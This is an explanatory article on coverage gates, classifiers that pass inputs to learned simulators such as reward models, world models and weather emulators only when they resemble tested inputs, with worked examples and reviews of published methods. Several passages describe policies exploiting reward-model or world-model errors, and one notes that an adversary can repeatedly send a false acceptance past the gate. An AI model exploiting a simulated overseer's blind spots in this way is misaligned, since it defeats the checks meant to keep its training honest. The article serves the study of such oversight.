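# Coverage classifiers as a gate on simulator inputs

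## Learned simulators and why their inputs are screened

A learned simulator is a machine-learning model used in place of something too costly, slow or dangerous to consult each time. This target might be a panel of human reviewers, a robot's surroundings or the atmosphere. Engineers fit the simulator to records of the target's behavior, then compare the two on further inputs, called the tested set. After that, they run the simulator alone, mostly on inputs that nobody has tried on the target. A coverage gate is a second learned model that screens each input and passes it to the simulator only if it classifies it as similar enough to the tested set. Rejected inputs go to a fallback, which may be the target itself.

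### Three simulators

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common way to make a language model's answers more helpful. The model writes answers, the answers are scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. People cannot score every answer in a training run, so developers collect a limited number of human preferences between pairs of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model is the simulator and the human reviewers are the target. Newer proposals also substitute a simulator for people. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has sketched a safety argument for AI debate in which a simulated human judge picks the winner.

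*World Models* (2026), a survey, defines a world model as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes over time and how those changes depend on an agent's actions. An agent can practise inside the model's predictions. Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), did this for the video game Minecraft. Its world model learned from 2,500 hours of video of people playing, with their keyboard and mouse actions attached, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The agent first copied human play, then improved on it by practising only inside the world model ("in imagination"). It was the first to obtain diamonds in the game from offline data alone. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trains robot policies in a learned world model in much the same way. Practice on a real robot takes time and hardware.

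The third case is a learned model that serves as a fast substitute for a physics code. Conventional weather forecasting solves equations of atmospheric motion numerically, which takes a great deal of computing. Pangu-Weather and its successors learn from a few decades of past weather states and produce a forecast far more quickly. Their target is the weather itself rather than the physics code's output, so researchers score both methods against what the atmosphere did.

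### Why the error depends on the input

A simulator's test result is an average over the test inputs. *Deep SPI* (2025), a paper on improving agents with world models, states that a designer can be certain only of the model's average accuracy on the data it learned from. In its example, an agent collecting data almost never takes a certain action in a certain group of states, so the world model has almost no evidence about where that action leads. The model's average accuracy is still good, because the action is too rare to affect it. A new policy planned inside the model may come to favour that action, which in the real environment leads to a region where every move incurs a loss.

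The most direct evidence on where world models go wrong comes from *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026). Hansen and Wang trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 control tasks, from robot manipulation to arcade games, and compared its predictions with what happened in the original environments. Errors clustered where the training data were thin, especially near the edge of the states the data covered. Given an unfamiliar maze, the model might put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. In Pong, a ball that had just scored might jump back into play. The images looked coherent throughout, so a downstream planner had no sign in the output that anything was wrong.

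Hansen and Wang also found three quantities, each computable at run time without labels, that rose with the real error across some 9,000 held-out sequences. This finding is the main reason to think a gate could work. The sequences all came from the 200 training tasks, though, so the correlation is better evidence about sparsely covered parts of those tasks than about inputs unlike anything in training. Resampling the training data to give neglected tasks more weight reduced the errors, which is evidence that thin coverage helps cause them.

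Reward models show a similar pattern, with worse consequences, because every score affects training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which documents a training recipe for reasoning models, reports that prompts outside the reward model's data often made training unstable or even caused it to collapse. The developers kept to prompts from the reward model's own preference data and removed those on mathematics and competitive programming. In an early experiment, leaving in the mathematics prompts lowered the score on AIME25, a competition-mathematics benchmark, by 2%. Larger reward models handled unfamiliar answers better, but the developers still screened the prompts.

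Results from weather forecasting are mixed. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) re-examined Pangu-Weather on cyclones from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than the numerical models overall, but did worse on the rare tracks that turn suddenly, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Other studies found that physics-based models did better on record-breaking weather. The obvious explanation seemed to be that the equations of motion still hold when conditions exceed historical records, whereas a model trained on past states might become less accurate.

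Later results mostly point the other way. *Beyond the record* (2026) tested probabilistic learned models, which forecast a range of outcomes, and found that they outperformed leading physics-based systems for most variables and lead times, even for values beyond local records. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, report the same for heat over land in every region they considered. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) examined 178 tropical cyclones and found that the two operational learned models improved on the physics ensemble by more near the cyclones than over the whole globe.

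Much of the disagreement comes from how forecasts are scored. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) shows that scoring only the extremes that occurred tends to favour the physics model, which predicts records more often, while penalising false alarms heavily favours the learned models. A local record may also be less unusual for a learned model than it sounds, since the training data could include similar conditions from elsewhere. Distance from the training data is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a forecast is wrong. A gate that rejected every forecast of a record would discard many good forecasts when people need them most.

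### Gate, simulator, fallback

Suppose a company wants to screen its chatbot's answers. A human panel decides, yes or no, whether the chatbot may give a particular answer to a particular customer. The panel is slow and expensive, so the company trains a model to predict its verdicts. The company then puts another 10,000 questions, called the tested set, to both the panel and the model and records where they agree.

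The gate gives each new question x a score g(x) for how closely it resembles the tested set. If g(x) reaches a threshold t, the model answers and the company acts on the answer. Otherwise, x goes to the fallback. RBC Borealis, the research institute of the Royal Bank of Canada, illustrates the need for such a separate system with a model that has learned to rate restaurant reviews in English. That model should not run on a review in Hungarian, however confident its output.

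The choice of fallback matters as much as the gate. The company can ask the panel, which takes time. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) used an equivalent fallback in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, where agents trained in a simulator queried an oracle wherever a learned model predicted they would err. A system can also halt or give no answer.

An early, informal version of the proposal appeared around 2023 in an online discussion of Comprehensive AI Services, Eric Drexler's picture of advanced AI as a collection of bounded services. In this version, an agent trains only in simulation, and an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it, learns from the same data. If the autoencoder reconstructs a new input badly, the input is treated as outside the simulator's distribution. The agent does not receive it, and control passes to a simpler,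 more trustworthy system. In a car, this might be an older lane-follower with one camera, backed up by a microcontroller that applies the brakes. The proposal includes the caveat that halting is not always safe, since a surgical robot that stops halfway may be more likely to kill the patient than one that continues. It also includes the strong claim that withholding control in this way lets a designer bound the probability of failure and prove the system safe enough for its task.

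A gate can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is an input that the gate accepts but the simulator gets wrong. A needless refusal is an input that the gate rejects but the simulator would have gotten right. The simulator is wrong when its output departs from its target, so correctly predicting a mistake by the panel does not count as a simulator error.

This invented example shows how the two errors trade off. Suppose 1,000 new questions arrive, 900 similar to the tested set and 100 unlike it, and the model gets 4% of the familiar questions and 40% of the unfamiliar ones wrong. Without a gate, it makes 76 errors. Suppose a gate then refuses 75 of the unfamiliar questions and mistakenly refuses 75 of the familiar ones, while the model's error rate within each group stays the same.

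| | Model would match the panel | Model would not match the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Gate accepts 850 questions | 807 correct verdicts | 43 false acceptances |
| Gate refuses 150 questions | 117 needless refusals | 33 errors caught |

The error rate among the verdicts the model gives falls from 7.6% to about 5.1%, and the panel hears 150 questions instead of 1,000. However, 117 of the 150 refusals are needless. A lower threshold would send fewer of these questions to the panel but let more errors through. Of the 43 false acceptances, 33 are familiar questions that the model gets wrong, so even a gate that recognised every unfamiliar question would still accept them.

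Some errors also occur on inputs that look familiar. Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe a driving agent whose simulator contained no emergency vehicles and whose inputs do not distinguish an ambulance from a large white car. A classifier that relied only on similarity between those inputs would count the ambulance as covered. The researchers' method for detecting such blind spots needs demonstrations or corrections from a person, and it works only if the blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe, such as the vehicle's size or colour.

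This arithmetic assumes that questions are chosen without regard to the gate. Someone trying to defeat the gate needs to find only one false acceptance and can then send it repeatedly, in which case the 5.1% no longer describes what the company will experience. A coverage gate lowers the simulator's error on ordinary inputs, but it does not guarantee that there are no false acceptances for an adversary to find.

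### Other names, and where the evidence comes from

"Coverage classifier" is a descriptive name for the gate, not an established term. The gate rejects novel inputs, but in chip design similar terms describe nearly the opposite, because novelty there is a reason to run the simulation. "Coverage" in that field measures how much of a circuit's behaviour the tests have exercised. *Supervised Learning for Coverage-Directed Test Selection in Simulation-Based Verification* (2022) trains classifiers to choose which test inputs to simulate, and Blackmore, Hodson and Schaal, in *Novelty-Driven Verification*, use machine learning to pick out the novel ones.

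Coverage classifiers are older than their name and have several others. Researchers who train agents from recorded data call them known-region detectors, and MOReL, a method from 2020, contains one. Machine learning researchers more broadly call them novelty or out-of-distribution detectors. Chemists who predict a compound's properties from its structure call the region where a model may be used the model's applicability domain.

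No one seems to have reported using a learned classifier to screen a simulated overseer's inputs for likeness to tested ones while another AI system trains on the overseer's verdicts, so much of the evidence about coverage gates comes from related methods. The exclusions in *Nemotron-Cascade* amount to a gate on a reward model, but people set its boundary by hand, and it screens prompts rather than the answers written by the model in training. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a learned detector of unfamiliar answers to make the choice among candidate answers more pessimistic, but not to refuse inputs. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) flags outlying answers in the reward model's internal representation as a sign that training has begun to exploit the reward. *Ask a strong LLM judge when your reward model is uncertain*, cited in *A Unifying Lens on Reward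 Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), states its design in its title. Its fallback is a second simulator rather than the human whose judgement is being simulated.

The closest published gate that has been tested against human verdicts comes from *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024). A language model compares two texts and gives a verdict only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. Otherwise the comparison passes to a stronger model, and if that model is also unsure, the system gives no verdict. For summaries of online posts, Jung and colleagues used 500 human-labelled comparisons to set the thresholds, aiming for 90% agreement with people. The system gave a verdict on 55.7% of comparisons and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, while GPT-4 met it in none of the splits when it had to judge every comparison.

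That is good evidence that selective use of a simulated judge can work. Unlike a coverage gate, the scheme is used to evaluate finished texts rather than to train a model, and it selects by confidence, which can be high on an input unlike anything in the tests. Jung and colleagues found that even GPT-4's own probabilities overstated its agreement with people. They had to build a better confidence measure from simulated annotators before the scheme could accept many comparisons.

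Results from world models also need some care because the target there is usually another program, and Hansen and Wang could cheaply check thousands of predictions against it. The company with the review panel pays for every comparison, and it will have far fewer of them near the boundary between the inputs its gate should accept and those it should reject.

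## How a coverage gate is trained and run

To build a coverage gate, a developer turns each tested input into a vector, chooses a formula that scores how closely a new vector resembles the tested ones, and uses held-back tested inputs to set a threshold. At run time, the gate compares each new input's score with the threshold. Published gates differ mainly in how they calculate the score.

### A gate for the review panel

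The company with the chatbot has 10,000 questions on which it has compared the panel with the model. It holds back 1,000 of them at random and keeps the other 9,000 as a reference set. An embedding model, which is a network that maps texts with similar meanings to nearby points, turns each question x into a vector φ(x) of several hundred numbers. The company can then calculate how far any question lies from the reference set:

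d_k(x) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x₍k₎)‖

Here x₍k₎ is the k-th nearest reference question, and the bars denote straight-line distance. With k = 10, a question counts as close only if at least ten reference questions lie near it, so one stray reference question can't make an untested topic look covered. The gate's score is the negative of this distance, g(x) = −d₁₀(x), so a higher score still means closer resemblance.

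The company next calculates d₁₀ for each of the 1,000 held-out questions and sorts the results from smallest to largest. The 950th value, which is the 95th percentile, becomes the largest distance the gate will accept. Suppose it is 0.42. A new question about a late parcel has a distance of 0.15, so the model answers it. A question about a battery that caught fire has a distance of 0.61, so it goes to the panel. If new questions come from the same source as the held-out ones, about 5% of them will have distances above 0.42 and go to the panel.

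The held-out questions must stay out of the reference set. A reference question lies at distance zero from itself, so a threshold calculated on the reference set would be too tight, and the gate would refuse more than 5% of ordinary questions. The company could instead use the 99th percentile, which would cut ordinary refusals to about 1% but let through more of the unusual questions. The data do not determine which percentile or embedding to use.

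The 5% figure applies only to ordinary questions. The procedure includes no unfamiliar questions, so the company has no estimate of how many of those the gate will accept. The procedure also doesn't use the panel's verdicts, so a new question surrounded by ten reference questions that the model got wrong would pass easily. The company could remove the model's failures from the reference set or use a score that accounts for errors directly.

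### Four kinds of score

Distance is the easiest score to build because it needs only the inputs and a way to represent them. In their review of outlier detection, Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out two weaknesses. In a space with many dimensions, many ordinary examples look like outliers. Distance also cannot reveal a difference that the features leave out, as with the ambulance. If the embedding puts "Can I return this?" and "Can I return this after opening it?" at almost the same point, the gate will accept both after the company has tested only one.

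A density score replaces the stored questions with a probability model p̂ that the company fits to their vectors:

g(x) = log p̂(φ(x))

Low density now indicates a novel input, so the threshold sits at the 5th percentile of the held-out scores. The gate no longer has to search through the reference set, but fitting a good probability model in hundreds of dimensions is hard. Like distance, density doesn't measure whether the simulator was right on inputs in a dense region.

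A gate's accuracy also depends on which vector it scores. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, tested several scores on a simulated car that had to keep out of an area its training drives had never entered. When they estimated density from the world model's internal state alone, the resulting safety monitor recognised only 56% of unsafe states. Scoring the state together with the proposed action raised this to 87%. They attribute the difference to world models often predicting a familiar-looking state after an unfamiliar action. In one of their examples, the car enters an unfamiliar hazard, but the world model predicts that it is somewhere safe. A gate that checks only the simulator's output can therefore miss these errors.

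An autoencoder's reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original vector and the rebuilt one, is often used as a proxy for density. It takes little compute, but an autoencoder that generalises well may also rebuild unfamiliar vectors accurately.

An ensemble score needs the target's outputs as well as the inputs. The company trains K simulators f₁, …, f_K on the same records, each from a different random starting point, and measures the variance of their outputs around the mean f̄:

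u(x) = (1/(K − 1)) · Σ ‖f_k(x) − f̄(x)‖²

Where records are plentiful, training pushes the simulators toward the same answer. Where records are scarce, the random starting points have more influence, and the answers differ more. Suppose five simulators estimate the probability that the panel would approve an answer. On a familiar question they give 0.91, 0.93, 0.90, 0.94 and 0.92, with a variance of 0.00025. On an unfamiliar one they give 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3, with a variance of 0.093. The gate refuses when this variance, u(x), is too high. This method requires training and running five simulators, although many designs reduce the computation by placing a few small predictors beside one large simulator.

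The method fails when every model makes the same mistake. Write each model's output as the target's answer f*(x), plus an error b(x) that all of them share, plus an error e_k(x) of its own:

f_k(x) = f*(x) + b(x) + e_k(x), so f_i(x) − f_j(x) = e_i(x) − e_j(x)

The shared error b(x) cancels out of the variance, however large it is. Suppose every tested question about a refund above £1,000 came from a business customer, and the panel always let the chatbot promise the refund. All five models may learn to approve any such promise. When a private customer asks, they all give a probability near 0.95, so the variance is close to zero and the gate accepts the input, though the panel would have refused. Adding more models trained on the same records does not reduce b(x).

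An ensemble's score can also fail to separate a lack of data from disagreement within the panel. If the score includes each model's own predicted spread, it may flag questions that divide the panel even when the company has tested many similar ones.

The fourth kind of score is a classifier trained on the simulator's known errors. It estimates

q(x) = P̂(simulator and target disagree | x)

and the gate accepts x only if q(x) is low enough. Of the four scores, only this one is trained on false acceptances directly, so it can catch errors on familiar questions. Such errors made up 33 of the 43 false acceptances in the invented example above. It needs a supply of errors to learn from, however. If the model is wrong on 4% of the tested set, the company has about 400 examples among its 10,000 questions. The classifier is also a learned model with the same tested set as the simulator, so its estimate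 may be poor on a question unlike any of them. A company could use it alongside a distance score and accept only the questions that pass both.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues built their blind-spot detector this way, though it predicts an agent's errors rather than a simulator's. They made a "real" version of two simple games, Catcher and Flappy Bird, each with a feature the agent couldn't observe. In the "real" Catcher, for example, some of the falling fruit was dangerous. An oracle, standing in for a human expert, labeled where the agent's actions were unacceptable.

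Several real situations could look identical to the agent, so one unacceptable action was enough to mark an observation as a blind spot, but no number of acceptable actions could prove it safe. Before training, the researchers used the Dawid–Skene algorithm, a standard statistical method, to estimate each observation's true label from its noisy ones. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, and duplicated blind-spot examples because these were rare. They set the threshold on a held-out 30% of the data so that the share of observations flagged there matched the estimated share of blind spots in the training data.

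The results depended heavily on how the labelled examples were collected. F1 is a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of blind spots found. With a strict oracle that accepted only the best action, F1 on unseen states was 0.99 when the examples came from randomly chosen states, but between 0.45 and 0.48 when they came from the oracle's demonstrations or its corrections of the agent. A more lenient oracle lowered the figures for demonstrations to between 0.15 and 0.27. An expert steers away from dangerous fruit, so its demonstrations contain few of the states in which the agent would go wrong. The company would face the same problem if it collected panel verdicts mainly on questions that its staff already knew how to handle.

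### MOReL

Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller from a fixed log of past behaviour. If training takes place inside a model learned from that log, the controller may learn to exploit the model's mistakes, as in the *Deep SPI* example. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) used a gate to prevent this.

Their gate divides pairs of a state s and an action a into known and unknown. Let P be the true distribution over next states and P̂ the learned one. Then:

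- (s, a) is known if the designer can guarantee that D_TV(P̂(·|s, a), P(·|s, a)) ≤ α.
- (s, a) is unknown otherwise.

D_TV is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The definition of the unknown region depends on what the designer can guarantee, so the region includes pairs on which the model is accurate but nobody can show it.

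No one can compute this distance without already having P. In practice, Kidambi and colleagues trained four networks and measured the largest disagreement between any two of them:

disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖f_i(s, a) − f_j(s, a)‖

A pair counts as unknown if disc(s, a) exceeds a threshold. The designer tunes this threshold, unlike the review panel's, which is based on a fixed share of held-out data.

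When the controller tries an unknown pair in the learned model, the fallback is to move it to an artificial absorbing state called HALT. The controller can never leave HALT and receives a reward of −κ at every step there, so it learns to avoid the unknown region during training. The method never checks refused pairs in the real environment, and the finished controller runs there without the gate.

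For the idealised version, Kidambi and colleagues prove that a controller's value in the penalised model cannot exceed its real value by much. The value is the expected sum of rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. If the learned model has the right starting states and κ equals the largest possible reward R, then

value in the penalised model ≤ real value + 2γRα/(1 − γ)²

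This bound is loose when γ is close to 1. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, values lie between −100 and 100, and the error term is 19,800α. Even α = 0.01 permits an overestimate of 198, nearly the whole range. The bound guarantees an overestimate below 1 only if α is about 0.00005 or smaller. The disagreement test does not establish any particular α, so the evidence for the practical method is mostly experimental.

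Those experiments covered four simulated walking tasks, each with five logs of about a million time steps. MOReL had the best average result on 12 of the 20 logs, while the strongest earlier method led on five. MOReL led on none of the logs for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running task. Kidambi and colleagues also ran the method without the gate. At its best, the ungated version often did about as well as earlier methods, but on two tasks its real performance fell after a few hundred updates as the controller began to exploit the model. With the gate, performance rose almost steadily, and the value in the penalised model never went far above the real one.

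A gate can't make up for experience missing from the log. On Ant, a four-legged walking task, MOReL scored 3,663 when the log came from a partly trained controller and 1,001 when it came from random behaviour. Under the theorem, the sooner a good controller would have to enter the unknown region, the more the penalised model may undervalue it.

### A gate that runs while the robot acts

The safety filter from Seo and colleagues applies a similar idea to a robot at work. The robot's world model compresses camera images into an internal state and predicts how each action will change it. A set of K small networks also predicts the next internal state, and each network outputs a bell-shaped distribution rather than a single point. The score is

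u = H(average of the K distributions) − average of the K values of H

where H is Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If every network predicts the same wide distribution, the two terms are equal and the score is zero. Randomness alone therefore does not count as unfamiliarity. The score rises only when the networks predict different distributions.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction, a method that turns scores on held-out data into a cut-off with a known error rate. Steps within one run of the robot depend on each other, so they treat each of N held-out runs as a single example. They summarise each run by a high percentile of its scores, sort the N summaries, and use the one at position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. On the panel's 1,000 distances with α = 0.05, the same rule would give the 951st value instead of the 950th.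 The guarantee limits how often the gate flags familiar runs, but the researchers acknowledge that it does not cover unfamiliar ones.

A plain gate could only reject an input once the robot had reached an unfamiliar situation, which might be too late. Seo and colleagues instead treat a score above the threshold as a failure, just as they do knocking over a block. They train a value function that estimates, for every state, whether the robot can still avoid both kinds of failure. Before each action, the system predicts the resulting state and checks its value. If the value is too low, a fallback policy chooses a different action.

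On the simulated car, the filter correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states recognised to 43%, while lowering it by 0.3 cut the share of safe states recognised to 85%. In a second test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one, from 1,000 random starting positions.

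| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Filter intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With a density score | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
| With total ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| With the entropy score above | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Compared with a filter that screened only for known failures, the entropy score reduced failures by ten percentage points. Successes rose by four points and time-outs by six. Total ensemble variance, which does not distinguish noise from uncertainty due to limited data, would have looked slightly better than the entropy score on failure rate alone, but the arm ran out of time in more than a quarter of trials.

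The researchers also tested a real robot arm playing Jenga. They trained its world model on 720 runs, 90 of which ended in failure, and then replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell less often with the uncertainty-aware filter than with the version that did not account for uncertainty. Seo and colleagues do not claim to guarantee zero failures. They assume that the robot starts in a safe and familiar state, and they note that the world model can be imprecise or biased even where the gate classifies the input as familiar, including when the ensemble's members share a mistake that the ensemble can't detect.

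### Filtering what the simulator imagines

A gate can also run after the simulator, removing some of its predictions before another system learns from them. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applied this to rollouts, the imagined sequences of events that train agents in DreamerV3, a predecessor of Dreamer 4. It added five small networks that predict the next observation in compressed form and used the variance formula above as the score.

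Uncertainty grows as a rollout gets longer, so a single threshold would penalise every long rollout. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of the score for each imagined step t. A step is risky if its score exceeds μ_t + 2σ_t, and the system discards a rollout if at least 25% of its steps are risky (four steps in a 16-step rollout). In their tests, separate statistics for each step worked better than a single mean and standard deviation for all steps.

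This threshold is relative, because it comes from the world model's own recent rollouts and not from inputs on which anyone has compared the model with the environment. If all the rollouts became less accurate together, the running mean could rise too, and the filter might discard no more than before. The filter is best seen as removing the least reliable part of the training material, whatever the quality of the rest.

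On a highway-driving task in the CARLA simulator, the agent earned an average reward of 476, against 375 for DreamerV3, and drove 502 metres, against 391. However, its crash intensity was worse, at 3,064 against 2,449. Besides adding the filter, Liu and colleagues rewarded the agent for seeking out situations in which the networks disagreed, so that it would collect data there. When they tested the parts separately, filtering alone improved on DreamerV3, but the combination did best.

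Performance improved as the number of networks in the ensemble rose from three to five, then levelled off. Giving each network a different random sample of the data made little difference. Five networks therefore seem to be enough to detect the disagreement that random starting points produce, but these results do not measure how many shared mistakes remain.

### Novelty as a cost in planning

Jing and Boularias, in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025), use a variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder whose compressed form follows a simple probability distribution. They train it on the same images as the world model, after a separate network has turned these into vectors. A planner then proposes many sequences of actions, and the world model predicts the states z₁, z₂, … that would follow each one. The autoencoder rebuilds each predicted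 state as y₁, y₂, … and the planner adds up the errors:

total cost = distance from the goal + w · Σ MSE(yᵢ, zᵢ)

MSE is the mean squared error, and the weight w determines how much novelty counts. The planner keeps the sequences with the lowest scores, generates new ones similar to them, and repeats. It has no novelty threshold above which it rejects a sequence, so one that ends close enough to the goal can still be chosen even if it passes through unfamiliar states.

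Jing and Boularias trained on deliberately small datasets and tested the planner on pushing loose particles, pushing a rope and moving a cloth. They used the Chamfer distance, which compares two sets of points, to measure how far the final arrangement was from the goal. The novelty cost reduced this distance from 0.391 to 0.362 for the particles, from 1.394 to 1.014 for the rope and from 9.228 to 5.372 for the cloth. Each figure is an average over only five scenes, and each improved result uses the best of the tested weights for that task. The best weight for the rope, w = 0.125, made the result for the particles worse than with no novelty cost.

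The autoencoder also scores predicted states without the actions that led to them. Seo and colleagues found this weakness in their density test, where the world model could turn an unfamiliar action into a familiar-looking state. The improvements suggest that many bad predictions look unusual, at least in these tasks, but the design offers little protection against those that look normal.

### Checking predictions after the fact

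Some detectors compare the target's actual response with the simulator's prediction. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) presents one for agents whose surroundings may suddenly change. It can't serve as an input gate because it needs the next real observation. For the review panel, that observation would be the verdict the company was trying to avoid paying for, whereas a robot receives a new observation at every step anyway.

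Let h be the world model's memory of past events, h₀ an empty memory, x the new image and z the model's internal state. The detector reports a novelty when

KL[p(z|h, x) ‖ p(z|h)] > KL[p(z|h, x) ‖ p(z|h₀)] − KL[p(z|h, x) ‖ p(z|h₀, x)]

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The left side is the model's surprise, meaning how far the new image moves its estimate of the state from what it predicted from memory alone. The right side measures how useful the image would be to a model with no memory. In familiar surroundings, predictions from memory are accurate and the surprise stays below the right side. Both sides come from the world model, so the designer doesn't have to tune a threshold.

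Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the detector on small mazes, Atari games and simulated robots. Its false alarm rate was 1% or less in every unchanged environment, while an ensemble detector that they tuned for comparison averaged 31% on Atari and 28% on the robots. The ensemble often reacted faster on the robot tasks, but perhaps partly because it raised alarms so easily. The new detector caught some changes at once, such as cars becoming invisible in the game Freeway. It took an average of 113 steps to detect increased damping in the joints of a four-legged robot, and its scores for that change separated changed from unchanged conditions barely better than chance.

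In one maze, the detector raised alarms for a different reason. During training, the agent always travelled from left to right and had no reason to look back at the door it had passed through. When the researchers disabled the goal, the agent saw the door from the other side, and the detector flagged the view as novel. The detector's accuracy in this test was 49%, and rose to 91% after the researchers retrained the agent from both sides of the maze. The alarm correctly indicated that the world model had little experience of the view, but it was false as a sign that the maze had changed, because the view had been possible all along.

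## What "covered" means, and the choices the data do not settle

"Covered" is ambiguous, as "novel" was in the maze experiment. It can mean that an input is near a tested one, is probable, belongs to a situation the designer has listed, or is one on which the simulator is accurate. Designers want accuracy, but they can observe it only by consulting the target. A gate therefore has to use a proxy, and the choice of proxy can reverse its decision.

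### Four definitions

Let f be the simulator, f* the target and x₁, …, xₙ the tested inputs, and let φ(x) be the vector that represents input x. Then x is

- near the tested set if d(φ(x), φ(xᵢ)) ≤ r for at least one tested input xᵢ, where d is a distance and r a radius;
- probable if p(φ(x)) ≥ λ, where p is the density of the inputs the gate will receive and λ is a cut-off;
- listed if (a₁(x), …, a_m(x)) ∈ S, where each aⱼ is an attribute, such as the topic or the type of customer, and S is the set of combinations the designer has approved;
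- within tolerance if ℓ(f(x), f*(x)) ≤ ε, where ℓ measures the gap between two outputs and ε is the largest acceptable gap.

For the company with the review panel, outputs are yes or no, so a question is within tolerance if the model's output matches the verdict the panel would give. The company must still decide whether one majority counts as the panel's answer, because if five reviewers split three to two, another five might have split the other way.

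An input can be near, probable or listed without being the other two. If staff add a few bizarre questions to the tested set, those questions are near (at distance zero) but improbable. When the company launches a product, questions about it immediately become probable, though nobody has tested any. A designer may list legal complaints among the topics the chatbot handles even though the tested set contains none.

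Other fields have their own names for these ideas. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) distinguishes an aircraft's operational design domain, which covers the images it could plausibly meet in service, from out-of-distribution checks, which look for atypical or inconsistent outputs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) introduced "out-of-model-scope" detection, which aims to catch a model's errors directly. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) likewise defines a model's scope as the inputs on which it is acceptably accurate, however far they are from its training data. The landing-system paper instead calls an image out of scope if it fails to activate the internal features on which the model's predictions are known to depend. A monitor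 can check this at run time, but it is another proxy for accuracy.

In chemistry, the term "applicability domain" combines these meanings of "covered". *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (2024) defines the domain as the inputs on which predictions should be reliable, then lists distance, distribution and expert judgement as ways to find it. The definition depends on how much error is tolerable, but the methods measure nearness, probability and membership of a list.

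Two questions show how far the proxies can differ from accuracy. In the first, a customer asks whether she can return earphones after opening the box. Hundreds of tested questions concern returns, and the model approves the chatbot's "yes" because the panel usually approved that answer. This time the panel would reject it, since the company doesn't take back opened earphones. In the second, a customer asks in twelve lines of rhyming verse where his parcel is. No tested question reads like this, but the chatbot sends the usual tracking link, and both the model and the panel approve.

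| | Opened earphones (model wrong) | Parcel in verse (model right) |
|---|---|---|
| Near a tested input | Yes | No |
| Probable | Yes | No |
| Listed, by topic and customer type | Yes | Yes |
| Within tolerance | No | Yes |

Gates based on nearness or density make the wrong decision in both cases. The list gets the verse right only because the designer left out writing style as an attribute. An attribute for opened earphones would catch the other question, but someone would first have to know that opening them mattered.

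Such cases occur in ordinary data too. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that a classifier often misclassifies some of its own training data. The paper therefore judges a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, wherever the inputs come from. In experiments that support this approach, Guérin and colleagues found that excellent scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by those scores does not identify the best one for catching errors. Removing misclassified examples from the training data produced better monitors, which lends some support to dropping the model's failures from the company's reference set.

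### Dividing the inputs into cells

Suppose the company describes each question by ten yes/no attributes, such as whether it mentions a refund or comes from a business customer. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, or cells, so if its 10,000 tests were spread evenly, each cell would receive nearly ten. With 20 attributes there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cells, and the same tests could fill at most 0.95% of them. For the same tests and simulator, a gate that accepts only questions from filled cells could therefore accept everything with ten attributes and, if questions were spread evenly across cells, refuse more than 99% with 20.

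Real questions are spread unevenly across the cells. If each of ten attributes applies to 10% of questions, independently of the others, then 10,000 tests will fill only about 280 of the 1,024 cells. Roughly 3,500 tests will fall in the one cell where no attribute applies. The empty cells are unusual combinations, where the company knows least about how the model will do.

A designer can avoid most empty cells by checking only small combinations of attributes. Twenty attributes form 190 pairs, and each pair has four possible values, which makes 760 combinations to cover. Each test exercises 190 of these, so 10,000 evenly spread tests would exercise each combination about 2,500 times. The tests would cover all 760 combinations but less than 1% of the full cells. Suppose a problem appears only when a private customer asks for a large refund on an opened product. It involves three attributes,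 so it could go unnoticed even if the results on every pair were good.

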